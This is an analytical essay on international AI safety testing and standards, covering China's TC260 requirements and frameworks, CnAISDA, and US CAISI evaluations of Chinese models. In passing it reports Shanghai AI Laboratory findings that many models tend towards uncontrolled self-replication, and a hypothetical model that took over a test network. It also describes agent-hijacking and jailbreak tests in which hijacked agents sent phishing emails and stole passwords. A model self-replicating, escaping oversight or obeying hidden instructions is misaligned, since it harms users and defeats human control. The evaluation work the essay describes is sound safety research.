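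Two years later, that trust broke down temporarily. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story, reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. As a result, Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The administration reversed the policy in October 2026, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about permanence. A Chinese institute could hardly have expected to regain access as Britain did. But the episode shows that access depends on decisions in Washington, and that membership of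 the network did not protect Britain's access.

The third argument is that testers may want to share **sensitive test data**, such as the details of a weapons test, only with governments they trust. The joint exercises provide little evidence for this. The language test used adapted public datasets, which the institutes then put online, and most tasks in the fraud and leakage strand also came from public sources. In February the network still listed what to share as an open question. AISI summarises a later Canadian contribution as a case for openness, except for datasets on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards.

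Governments and companies seem to handle the most sensitive material in smaller groups. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting on AI security, according to the joint statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance includes only four of the ten members of the safety institute network. Developers also work with individual governments. Anthropic and Singapore, for example, announced technical exchanges on model evaluation that month. The need for secrecy is a good reason for a few governments to use closed channels, but a weak reason to exclude China from work on methods that the network publishes anyway.

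### What is lost without China

The most serious objection is that the system leaves out Chinese models. Neither model in the language test was Chinese. The report on Singapore's strand of the agent test does not name its two models, but the open-weight one did not officially support Mandarin, so it was probably not Chinese either. Both exercises still included Mandarin among the test languages, with speakers supplied by other members.

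This gap is partly the members' own choice, because anyone can download and test an open-weight Chinese model. But without Chinese cooperation, members can't examine a closed model before release, learn what safeguards the developer uses internally, or get the developer to act on a bad result. Pre-release access matters more as the best models in both countries become more dangerous, because testing an open-weight model after release is too late to stop people from copying it.

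The network's legitimacy is a problem even among its members. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of African evaluation projects, classes Kenya's part in the language test as "extractive collaboration". Singapore built the tools, ran the tests and led the analysis. Kenya annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the section on them, but had no recorded right to choose the models or repeat the work. Kenya did more in the agent exercise, writing ten of the fraud tasks and the tools for them. Even so, a country that checks translations has much less influence than one with a vote on an ISO text.

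Outsiders disagree about how much this matters. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, calls the network one of the most tangible innovations of the AI summits, and wants to link it to the UN's scientific panel on AI so that more countries help decide what to measure. OpenAI has also proposed building on the network. At a conference in October 2026, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called for minimum testing standards and safety institutes everywhere, while America's national cyber director rejected leaving security to slow international institutions (The Straits Times, *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*). Britain, which coordinates the network, now says it wants "a single set of global principles and standards" and plans to pursue this through the G20, which includes China. That suggests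 the British government does not think an allied group is enough.

The fear of rival standards has less support so far. China produced its own version of the Seoul company commitments through an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry. Seventeen companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, while only three Chinese companies had signed the original by early 2025. Singer and colleagues see this as a form of convergence, in which a foreign idea spreads through domestic institutions. Separate texts could still cause problems later if they required incompatible tests, but voluntary promises to assess risk do not conflict in that way.

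### China's counterpart, CnAISDA

China's counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. It is a coalition of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University. Other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. One of these, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, tests AI models. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little to do with AI and may be there to represent industry.

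Several people involved have warned publicly about extreme risks. Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would be eliminated if it did nothing about AI. Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, has co-written a paper on losing control of AI systems. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has publicly championed the association, though she is not on its website.

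CnAISDA can speak for China abroad and advise the government at home. Singer and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. The British institute started with about £50 million a year and grew to more than 100 employees. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its phone number belonged to Tsinghua. CnAISDA does not test models itself, but some of its members do, and they check, among other things, whether a model will give advice on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of those tests is sometimes unclear.

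Its founding document is more ambitious, calling for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and for more cooperation among standards organisations. These are close to the subjects that the Oxford paper gave to the Seoul signatories.

The dates suggest that being shut out of the network was not why China set up CnAISDA. In September 2024, two months before the network's launch, Zeng showed a slide at the UN naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", nearly a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. He had announced a similar body in June. The Seoul statement dates from May, so a sense of being left out may have played some part. But Singer and colleagues trace the idea to the founding of the British and American institutes at Bletchley, a summit China had been invited to. The scientists wanted a counterpart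 so that they could join the discussion, and the government probably supported it mostly for the same reason.

Domestic politics better explains why CnAISDA is so weak. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role during 2024, and forming a coalition meant the government did not have to choose between them. The leadership's priority was economic growth, which a body without powers over developers would not impede. The Chinese name reflects this priority by putting development before safety, the reverse of the English order. Even if the network had admitted China in 2024, CnAISDA would probably still have had no power to test a Chinese company's model before release.

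Exclusion from the network limits what CnAISDA can achieve abroad. China had no official institute when the network began, but that can't fully explain its absence, because France was a founding member and didn't announce its own institute until January 2025. The United States has also put BAAI, a leading member of the association, on its export blacklist, which makes even informal contact with it riskier for Americans. Other governments have more freedom. British officials have approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Chinese testers can therefore work with individual members of the network, at least on topics that rivals can safely share, but they have no say in the guidance the network publishes.

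## 2023–2025: China writes its own AI safety standards

The rules that Chinese AI companies had to meet in these years came from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, not from CnAISDA or the safety institutes. In February 2024 TC260 published detailed tests for generative AI services, and that September it published a framework that listed weapons misuse and loss of control among the risks of AI. By the end of 2025 China had official language on severe risks, but its detailed tests did not cover those risks.

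### From guidance to regulatory practice

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, which also represents the country in ISO, but in practice the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) directs it. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, calls the CAC the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC therefore both enforces the rules on AI services and guides the committee that decides how companies show they have met them.

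In 2023 the CAC and other ministries issued the Interim Measures, China's main regulation on generative AI. Article 17 requires a security assessment of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) then set out how to do the assessment and told companies to submit a report on it when they file a service with the regulator. SESEC describes it as a supporting document for the Measures. In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a revised version as a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect that November.

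The national standard is formally voluntary, as its "GB/T" number indicates. But a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to go through filing, and the standard's introduction says it supports that procedure. A company that ignores it would have to persuade the regulator some other way. (The 2024 document allowed this if the company could prove that its own measures were equally safe.)

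TC260 turned the technical document into a national standard in only 14 months, but it had a finished text to revise and needed no other country's agreement. The 2025 standard lists 41 drafting organisations, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. None is a foreign company, although the Chinese arms of IBM and Intel had contributed to CESI's white paper in 2018. Their absence may have more to do with the subject than with rivalry, since American drafters would be of little use for a standard that supports Chinese content regulation.

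### The 31 risks

Both versions of the requirements use the same list of 31 risks, in five categories. Companies must write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions to find out whether a model's answers contain any of them, with a minimum number for each risk:

| Category | Risks | What it includes | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography, false information | 400 |
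| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breaches of privacy | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance | 40 |

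The minimums add up to 1,130, and the company chooses how to distribute the rest. About a third of the compulsory questions fall under "socialist core values". That category covers subversion, separatism and the national image, which are about protecting the state, but also the promotion of terrorism and ethnic hatred, which many countries restrict. Companies must also keep a library of at least 10,000 filtering keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each risk in the first category and 100 for each in the second.

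No item on the list names weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. A tester could put a question about nerve gas under harm to health or under "other content prohibited by laws", but the company does not have to include one.

The model then has to pass these tests:

| What testers check | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
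| Answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test requires a model to discuss certain subjects acceptably, so developers can't pass it with a model that refuses everything. The questions must cover 13 subjects, nine of them about China, including the political system, ethnicity, history and "heroic martyrs".

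The 2025 national standard kept the same numbers but changed their status. The 90 per cent pass mark is a requirement in the body of the standard, while the refusal rates, question bank sizes and list of risks are in annexes marked "for reference". It also added some ordinary security rules, such as regular checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave).

### One chatbot goes through the tests

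Suppose the developer in the ISO/IEC 42001 example, whose model took over a defended test network in 12 of 20 attempts, is a Chinese company that wants to launch the model as a public chatbot.

The company first checks the sources of its training data. It samples 500 posts from a web forum and finds illegal or "unhealthy" content in 30 of them. That is 6 per cent, above the 5 per cent limit, so the company cannot use the forum. After it filters the rest of its data, its staff read 4,000 items and reject 120, which leaves 97 per cent acceptable. A software scan of a tenth of the data finds 98.5 per cent acceptable, and the data passes.

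Next the company puts 1,000 questions to the model. Reviewers check the unfiltered answers and find a listed risk in 70. Software checks the answers to a second set of 1,000 questions and finds 60 failures. The model therefore passes more than 90 per cent of each set. It also refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse. But it refuses 24 of the 300 it should answer, or 8 per cent, mostly because its training has made it too likely to refuse questions about Chinese history. The company retrains the model and repeats the tests, and this wrongful refusal rate falls to 3 per cent.

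Under the 2024 rules, the company could do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it did the work itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the overall assessment and for its legal side had to sign the report. The company then filed the report, and no step in the process assessed how well the model could attack a network.

The pass mark would be unsuitable for severe risks even if the questions covered them. A model can give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass. If ten of the sampled questions asked for help making a pathogen, the model could answer all ten in full and lose only one percentage point. An average score works tolerably well for insults or false advertising, where each bad answer does limited damage, but even one correct set of instructions for a weapon may be too many. The tests also measure what the model says with its refusals on, whereas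 a test for dangerous capabilities would switch them off.

Still, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the standard fixes the sample and the pass mark, so the company cannot choose its own threshold. When the government cared enough about a risk, the committee set numerical requirements for it, even while the technology was changing quickly. The task was admittedly easier because a reviewer can judge whether an answer insults a martyr more readily than whether it would help a terrorist. But CSET, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese developers.

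### The warning that stayed outside the tests

The 2024 document did mention severe risks. Its general provisions told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But this was in chapter 4, and the compulsory assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so a company could receive a perfect report without acting on the warning.

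The 2025 national standard does not repeat the warning in its requirements or its list of risks. The omission probably matters little in practice, since nobody previously had to test for the things it covered. The warning may have been left out because a vague instruction to pay attention is hard to assess and fits badly in a national standard, or because TC260 had by then moved the subject to a separate document with no pass marks.

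### Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0

That document was TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, released on 9 September 2024. It sorts risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use, and pairs each risk with technical measures. It is non-binding. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, and a third version came in 2026. The national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of Version 2.0 under the CAC's guidance, according to the official statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

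Version 1.0 was already specific about **weapons misuse**. It warned that AI could greatly lower the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It also mentioned cyber weapons that find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically. It told developers to keep sensitive data in these fields out of training and to get better at tracing what people use their systems for.

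Version 2.0 explains the danger better. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-run China Daily, quotes the framework's warning that extremists could exploit weapons knowledge in broad training datasets, along with tools that let a model look up further documents. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training inevitably takes in such knowledge. But the remedy they quote, in nearly the same words as in 2024, is to exclude sensitive data from training. That solves only part of the problem if some of the knowledge gets in anyway or the model can look it up.

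The largest change was on loss of control. Version 1.0 covered it in one sentence at the end of a list of ethical risks, which said AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The matching countermeasure was little more than emergency controls for AI in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure. Version 2.0 says sudden leaps in AI's intelligence cannot be ruled out. It adds preventing loss of control to its governance principles, and an appendix says humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. It proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, saw the inclusion of these risks and of weapons of mass destruction as one of the most important updates.

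Version 1.0 was mostly favourable to **open-weight models**. It noted that security flaws in a base model can spread to models built from it, but it also recommended releasing AI technology under open-source terms to make the supply chain more secure. Version 2.0 adds that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. That is fair for misuse, although version 1.0 had raised the risk of inherited flaws a year earlier. They find the countermeasure unsatisfying because it only tells developers to strengthen their assessment of how flaws spread. This would not stop a criminal from deliberately retraining a model. The proposed circuit breakers would not help either, since a developer cannot switch off a copy running on someone else's computer.

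Version 2.0 also introduced a scale for grading risk. Version 1.0 had called for grading AI systems, and for registering those whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold, without giving levels or a figure. As SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports, the new text names five levels:

1. Low risk
2. Moderate risk
3. Considerable risk
4. Major risk
5. Extremely serious risk

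The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Grading by intelligence leaves room for a capability threshold like those in Western developers' frontier safety frameworks, but grading by how widely a system is used could work against one. A very capable unreleased model has few users, so it might get a lower grade than a weaker model that runs on millions of phones, even though the unreleased model could be stolen or cause harm inside the company. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme relatively high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and the framework leaves each sector's regulators to adapt it.

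TC260 quickly began turning the frameworks into standards. Four months after version 1.0, it published a draft plan for the standards needed to implement it. The first to take effect covered the labelling of AI-generated content, probably because labelling served the government's established interest in controlling information. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a national standard on risk grading. Work on severe risks was slower. The guidelines it issued one week after version 2.0, on how companies should respond to AI emergencies, cover harmful content, data leaks and attacks on AI systems, in four tiers of severity. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, they refer briefly to AI that shares hacking techniques and do not mention loss of control.

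### Where the ideas came from

The frontier-risk language resembles what foreign researchers and governments were saying at the time. The debate around the Bletchley summit in November 2023 regularly covered AI that helps novices make weapons, deceives people or copies itself. The warning in the generative AI requirements came out four months after the summit but may well be older than it. A draft of the requirements dates from October 2023, and in the note to its translation of the final text, CSET mentions a new supply-chain clause as a notable addition since the draft but does not mention the warning.

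Version 1.0 of the framework cites no foreign text. It names dangers similar to those in the safety frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI had published by then, but it doesn't use those companies' method of testing for dangerous capabilities, as one would expect if its drafters had worked closely from them. This looks more like ideas picked up from a shared international discussion than like copying. Hong does describe version 2.0 as aligning with international norms. But according to Jiang's report of his commentary, the measures he compares to American and European approaches are about labelling AI-generated content, so the comparison is weak evidence about where the language on weapons and loss of control came from.

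By 2025 Chinese researchers were also producing their own evidence. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had helped to draft the 2024 requirements, tested 21 language models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, for instance when someone was about to reduce their computing resources. More than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. TC260 had used that phrase in its texts a year and a half earlier, so the study can't be its source, but it gave the committee a domestic reason to keep it. Other research can't usefully be classed as Chinese or foreign. Researchers at Peking University and other Chinese institutions, for example, worked with colleagues at Stanford and Princeton to test AI models that design proteins, and got past their safeguards in up to 70 per cent of attempts.

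Some of the people who write TC260's standards share these concerns. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar, and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek are among the main drafters of the 2025 national standard. In an article in *Science* that year, they and other Chinese experts noted the possibility of "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models, suggested more caution with frontier systems, and pointed out that Chinese regulation exempts research and the open release of models. These drafters therefore knew about the gap, so what the standard leaves out is unlikely to be due to ignorance.

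The government also had its own motives. Sheehan and Singer observe that the Communist Party has an additional reason to worry about loss of control, because an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the Party's. The CAC has an institutional interest too. Geopolitechs argues that the CAC has avoided new binding laws since its rules on generative AI and keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates. Commercial ambition is clearer in a different document, the national guide to standards for the AI industry, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南* (2024), whose stated aim is to seize an early lead in AI. That ambition better explains why China writes many AI standards than why some of them mention bioweapons.

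Version 1.0 shows China's wish to lead in global AI governance. Its first page presents the framework as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, and TC260 published an official English translation. The text supports a UN institution for AI, calls for developing countries to have more say and encourages Chinese companies to help develop international safety standards. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that version 2.0 is mainly for readers in China. They note that China released it during a domestic cybersecurity week and presented a different initiative, on spreading the use of AI, at the UN General Assembly the following week. They also point out that version 1.0 led to Chinese standards. Their argument is persuasive, and it makes the warnings more credible, because China would not need drafting groups or an implementation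 plan if the warnings were only diplomatic language.

Rivalry with the United States did influence the Chinese texts, mostly in their treatment of supply chains. The safety risks listed in version 1.0 include "certain countries" using technology barriers and export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools. Under the 2024 requirements, companies had to assess whether their supply of chips was secure. American export controls also gave Beijing a reason to favour open models, which version 1.0 recommends in its section on supply chains. This may be part of why version 2.0 offers so little against the misuse of open models. If so, competition weakened the Chinese guidance on one of the risks that most concern other countries, since anyone abroad can download the models.

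## 2025: The United States ties AI standards to competition with China

On 3 June 2025, two months after China issued its national standard for generative AI, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre stayed within NIST and kept the task of testing models for some severe risks. Lutnick also told it to study Chinese models and to help the United States dominate international AI standards.

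### What changed in the mandate

The old institute focused on understanding the risks of AI systems and advising on how to reduce them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). The Commerce Department's launch announcement of November 2023 and the institute's own strategy of May 2024 set out its duties. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out CAISI's duties.

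| Subject | AI Safety Institute | CAISI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Test advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers | The same, through unclassified tests of risks to national security | Kept, but narrower |
| Risks covered | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Narrower |
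| Guidance and standards | Support standards for safety, security and testing | Write guidelines on security and help industry develop voluntary standards | Kept, without the word "safety" |
| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | No task | Dropped |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Assess adversaries' systems, their adoption, possible backdoors and "malign foreign influence" | Added |
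| Other countries | Work with foreign institutes on safety science | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and help "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards" | Replaced |

CAISI therefore kept the duties closest to a frontier AI safety standard. Most of what it lost, such as the work on authenticating content, has little to do with severe risks. The exception is loss of control. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the old institute helped to carry out, listed the ability to evade human control among the dangers of powerful models. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the June statement does not mention loss of control. The risks it lists follow the words "such as", so others could be included, but loss of control may not count as "demonstrable", because testers can demonstrate an attack on a practice network much more easily than a model's tendency to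 escape oversight. Three months later, by contrast, TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle of its second framework.

NIST's 2019 plan also aimed for American leadership, but through open, consensus-based work. Dominance is a different goal and is hard to achieve in ISO, where the United States has one vote. Announcing that goal probably makes it harder to achieve.

### The AI Action Plan

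In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which has a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. It names the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the ITU and ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. China does not belong to the OECD or the G7. According to the plan, too many of these bodies' efforts promote burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or reflect attempts by Chinese companies to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Only the last criticism concerns China, and it recalls the ITU drafts of 2019.

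The plan directs the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in diplomatic and standards bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence. It does not direct them to propose an international test for weapons misuse or cyberattack. A separate part of the plan assigns testing for such risks to CAISI as domestic work, without connecting it to standards diplomacy.

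The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk management framework, which ISO/IEC 42001 cites. It called for evaluations of Chinese frontier models' capabilities and alignment with state narratives, as the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* notes.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

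CAISI published the first of these evaluations on 30 September. It compared three models from DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the gap was widest on software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than DeepSeek's best.

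Two of the security tests found large differences between DeepSeek's most secure model and the American models. The first tested agent hijacking, the hidden-instruction attack from the joint exercise that Singapore led. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. In the second test, CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique to make openly malicious requests. The DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of them, and the American reference models answered 8 per cent.

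NIST announced that DeepSeek models cost more than comparable American ones, but its figure, a 35 per cent saving, comes from a single American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini. The jailbreaking result matters less for open-weight models, including both DeepSeek's and OpenAI's gpt-oss, because users can train the refusals away.

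The political test is the least useful for safety. According to the security news site iHLS, CAISI asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Nobody tested the American models for their own government's narratives. The test is also nearly the opposite of the Chinese one. TC260's standard, which DeepSeek helped to draft, requires models to avoid answers that harm the national image, while CAISI marks down answers that repeat the party line. A model probably couldn't satisfy both on a question about Xinjiang. The findings may be accurate, and they matter to someone choosing a chatbot, but the two countries could hardly build a shared standard on them.

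In the announcement, Lutnick presented the evaluation as a contest. He called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates".

### The 2026 evaluations

The main figure in the next report, CAISI (2026), is that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI calculated the lag with a method based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. Each model *i* gets an ability score θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty score δ*ⱼ*. The chance that the model solves the task is

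*p* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI looked for the scores that best fit the results, gave equal weight to five fields (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and put the abilities on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

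The lag depends on the choice of tasks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as two-month-old American models. CAISI committed to its list in advance and included unpublished tests, which developers can't train on, so its estimate is probably better. But only one of the five fields concerns a severe risk, so the lag is a better measure of who is ahead than of how dangerous the model is. The cost finding had also changed, with DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI reported this plainly, which counts against the suspicion that it publishes only what suits Lutnick.

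CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, comes much closer to a safety evaluation. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 under its former name, Zhipu. The report leaves out prices and political narratives, and covers general capability, cyber skills, agent security and safeguards. In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 completed 21 per cent of the possible steps, compared with 57 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but when CAISI gave it ten attack-building tasks without saying they were malicious, it never refused. A standard that tested refusals only with openly malicious requests would therefore not detect that failure.

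For the capability tests, CAISI turned off the American models' external filters but did not disable the refusals that developers had trained into all the models. The hypothetical cyberattack standard would have required CAISI to disable those refusals too. CAISI also notes that its safeguard results are only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse an open-weight model.

| Finding | Main use |
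|---|---|
| Hijacking: 12 times as likely with DeepSeek in 2025; no success against GLM-5.2 with 31 public attacks | Safety standard: other testers could repeat the method |
| Building attacks on Chrome's engine: GLM-5.2 21%, Mythos Preview 57% | Safety standard: measures a dangerous capability, though CAISI set no threshold |
| Sensitive biology questions: GLM-5.2 answered more than American models, fewer than other Chinese models | Safety standard, with caution: CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate |
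| Jailbreaking: DeepSeek 94%, American models 8% | Safety standard, mainly for models whose weights are closed |
| Overall lag of eight months | Comparing countries |
| Cost per task | Comparing products |
| Party narratives: four times as many | Comparing politics |
| Downloads of DeepSeek models: up nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025 | Market share, though wide use also increases the number of people a flaw could harm |

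The safety findings come from ordinary technical work that would be just as useful if the models came from another country. A standard based on them would have to apply to American models too. GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so a capability threshold that covered one would cover both.

### Money, staff and publication

Competition with China gave CAISI more work, but public figures show no increase in its funding. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Congress had set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024.

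The centre's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Straight Arrow News, *Third AI leader out in a year*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. That autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name followed a government-wide switch to the term "super intelligence". Some experts quoted in Terrill (2026), *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

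The centre also publishes less. Hsiao (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, writes in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration told the centre on 10 June to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so at least one report on a Chinese model came out more than a month later. Perhaps the order did not cover Chinese models or had exceptions. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News.

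One useful test, DualChem, appeared in October. The centre developed it with a private company, Scale AI, and it has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models, which usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes a researcher who found no sign that the models weighed risk against benefit. A safety standard could use this sort of test. But the partnership dates from February 2025, before the centre's mandate changed, and Scale keeps the questions secret, so other countries' testers would need permission to use them.

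Meanwhile, decisions were moving to the White House. In October it planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to its science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The two sides had struggled to coordinate. Some observers told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics feared that officials might soften its findings to please the industry.

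An executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the White House finished the framework for these tests but did not publish it. In November it refused to release key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It may be reasonable to keep the questions in a weapons-related test secret, but if the whole procedure is secret, standards bodies can't adopt it and outsiders can't check whether the tests are any good.

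### Standards for AI agents

CAISI's most direct work on standards is about AI agents. In January 2026 it asked the public for information on how to secure them, and in February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative with three strands: industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters because a company needs to know which agent took an action and who authorised it.

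Competition is part of the justification for the first strand, but the technical work began earlier. The institute published research on agent hijacking in January 2025, five months before its name changed. Tests for hijacking help protect users from outside attackers. They do not show whether an agent that nobody has hijacked would break into a system to help it finish its task, a risk closer to loss of control.

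The initiative has not yet led to a formal standard for testing agents' safety. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, pointed out in November that older tests check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked a flight, and miss errors along the way. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* summarises his view and adds that the government has no standard process for testing how safely agents operate.

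### Did competition save the testing body or redirect it?

Observers disagreed about the new mandate from the start. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name with bipartisan support (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), writing at the Harvard Kennedy School the day after the announcement, saw a continued commitment to standards but a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". A month later, Carvao was more critical, describing a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

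There is good evidence that the competitive case helped the centre survive. An administration that disliked safety regulation could have closed it, as it did with much of the foreign aid agency. Instead, the centre kept its weapons and cyber tests and its place in the international testing network. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But competition was not the only reason it survived. OpenAI also asked for more money and support for the centre, and any government would have worried about models that could break into real networks, whatever China did.

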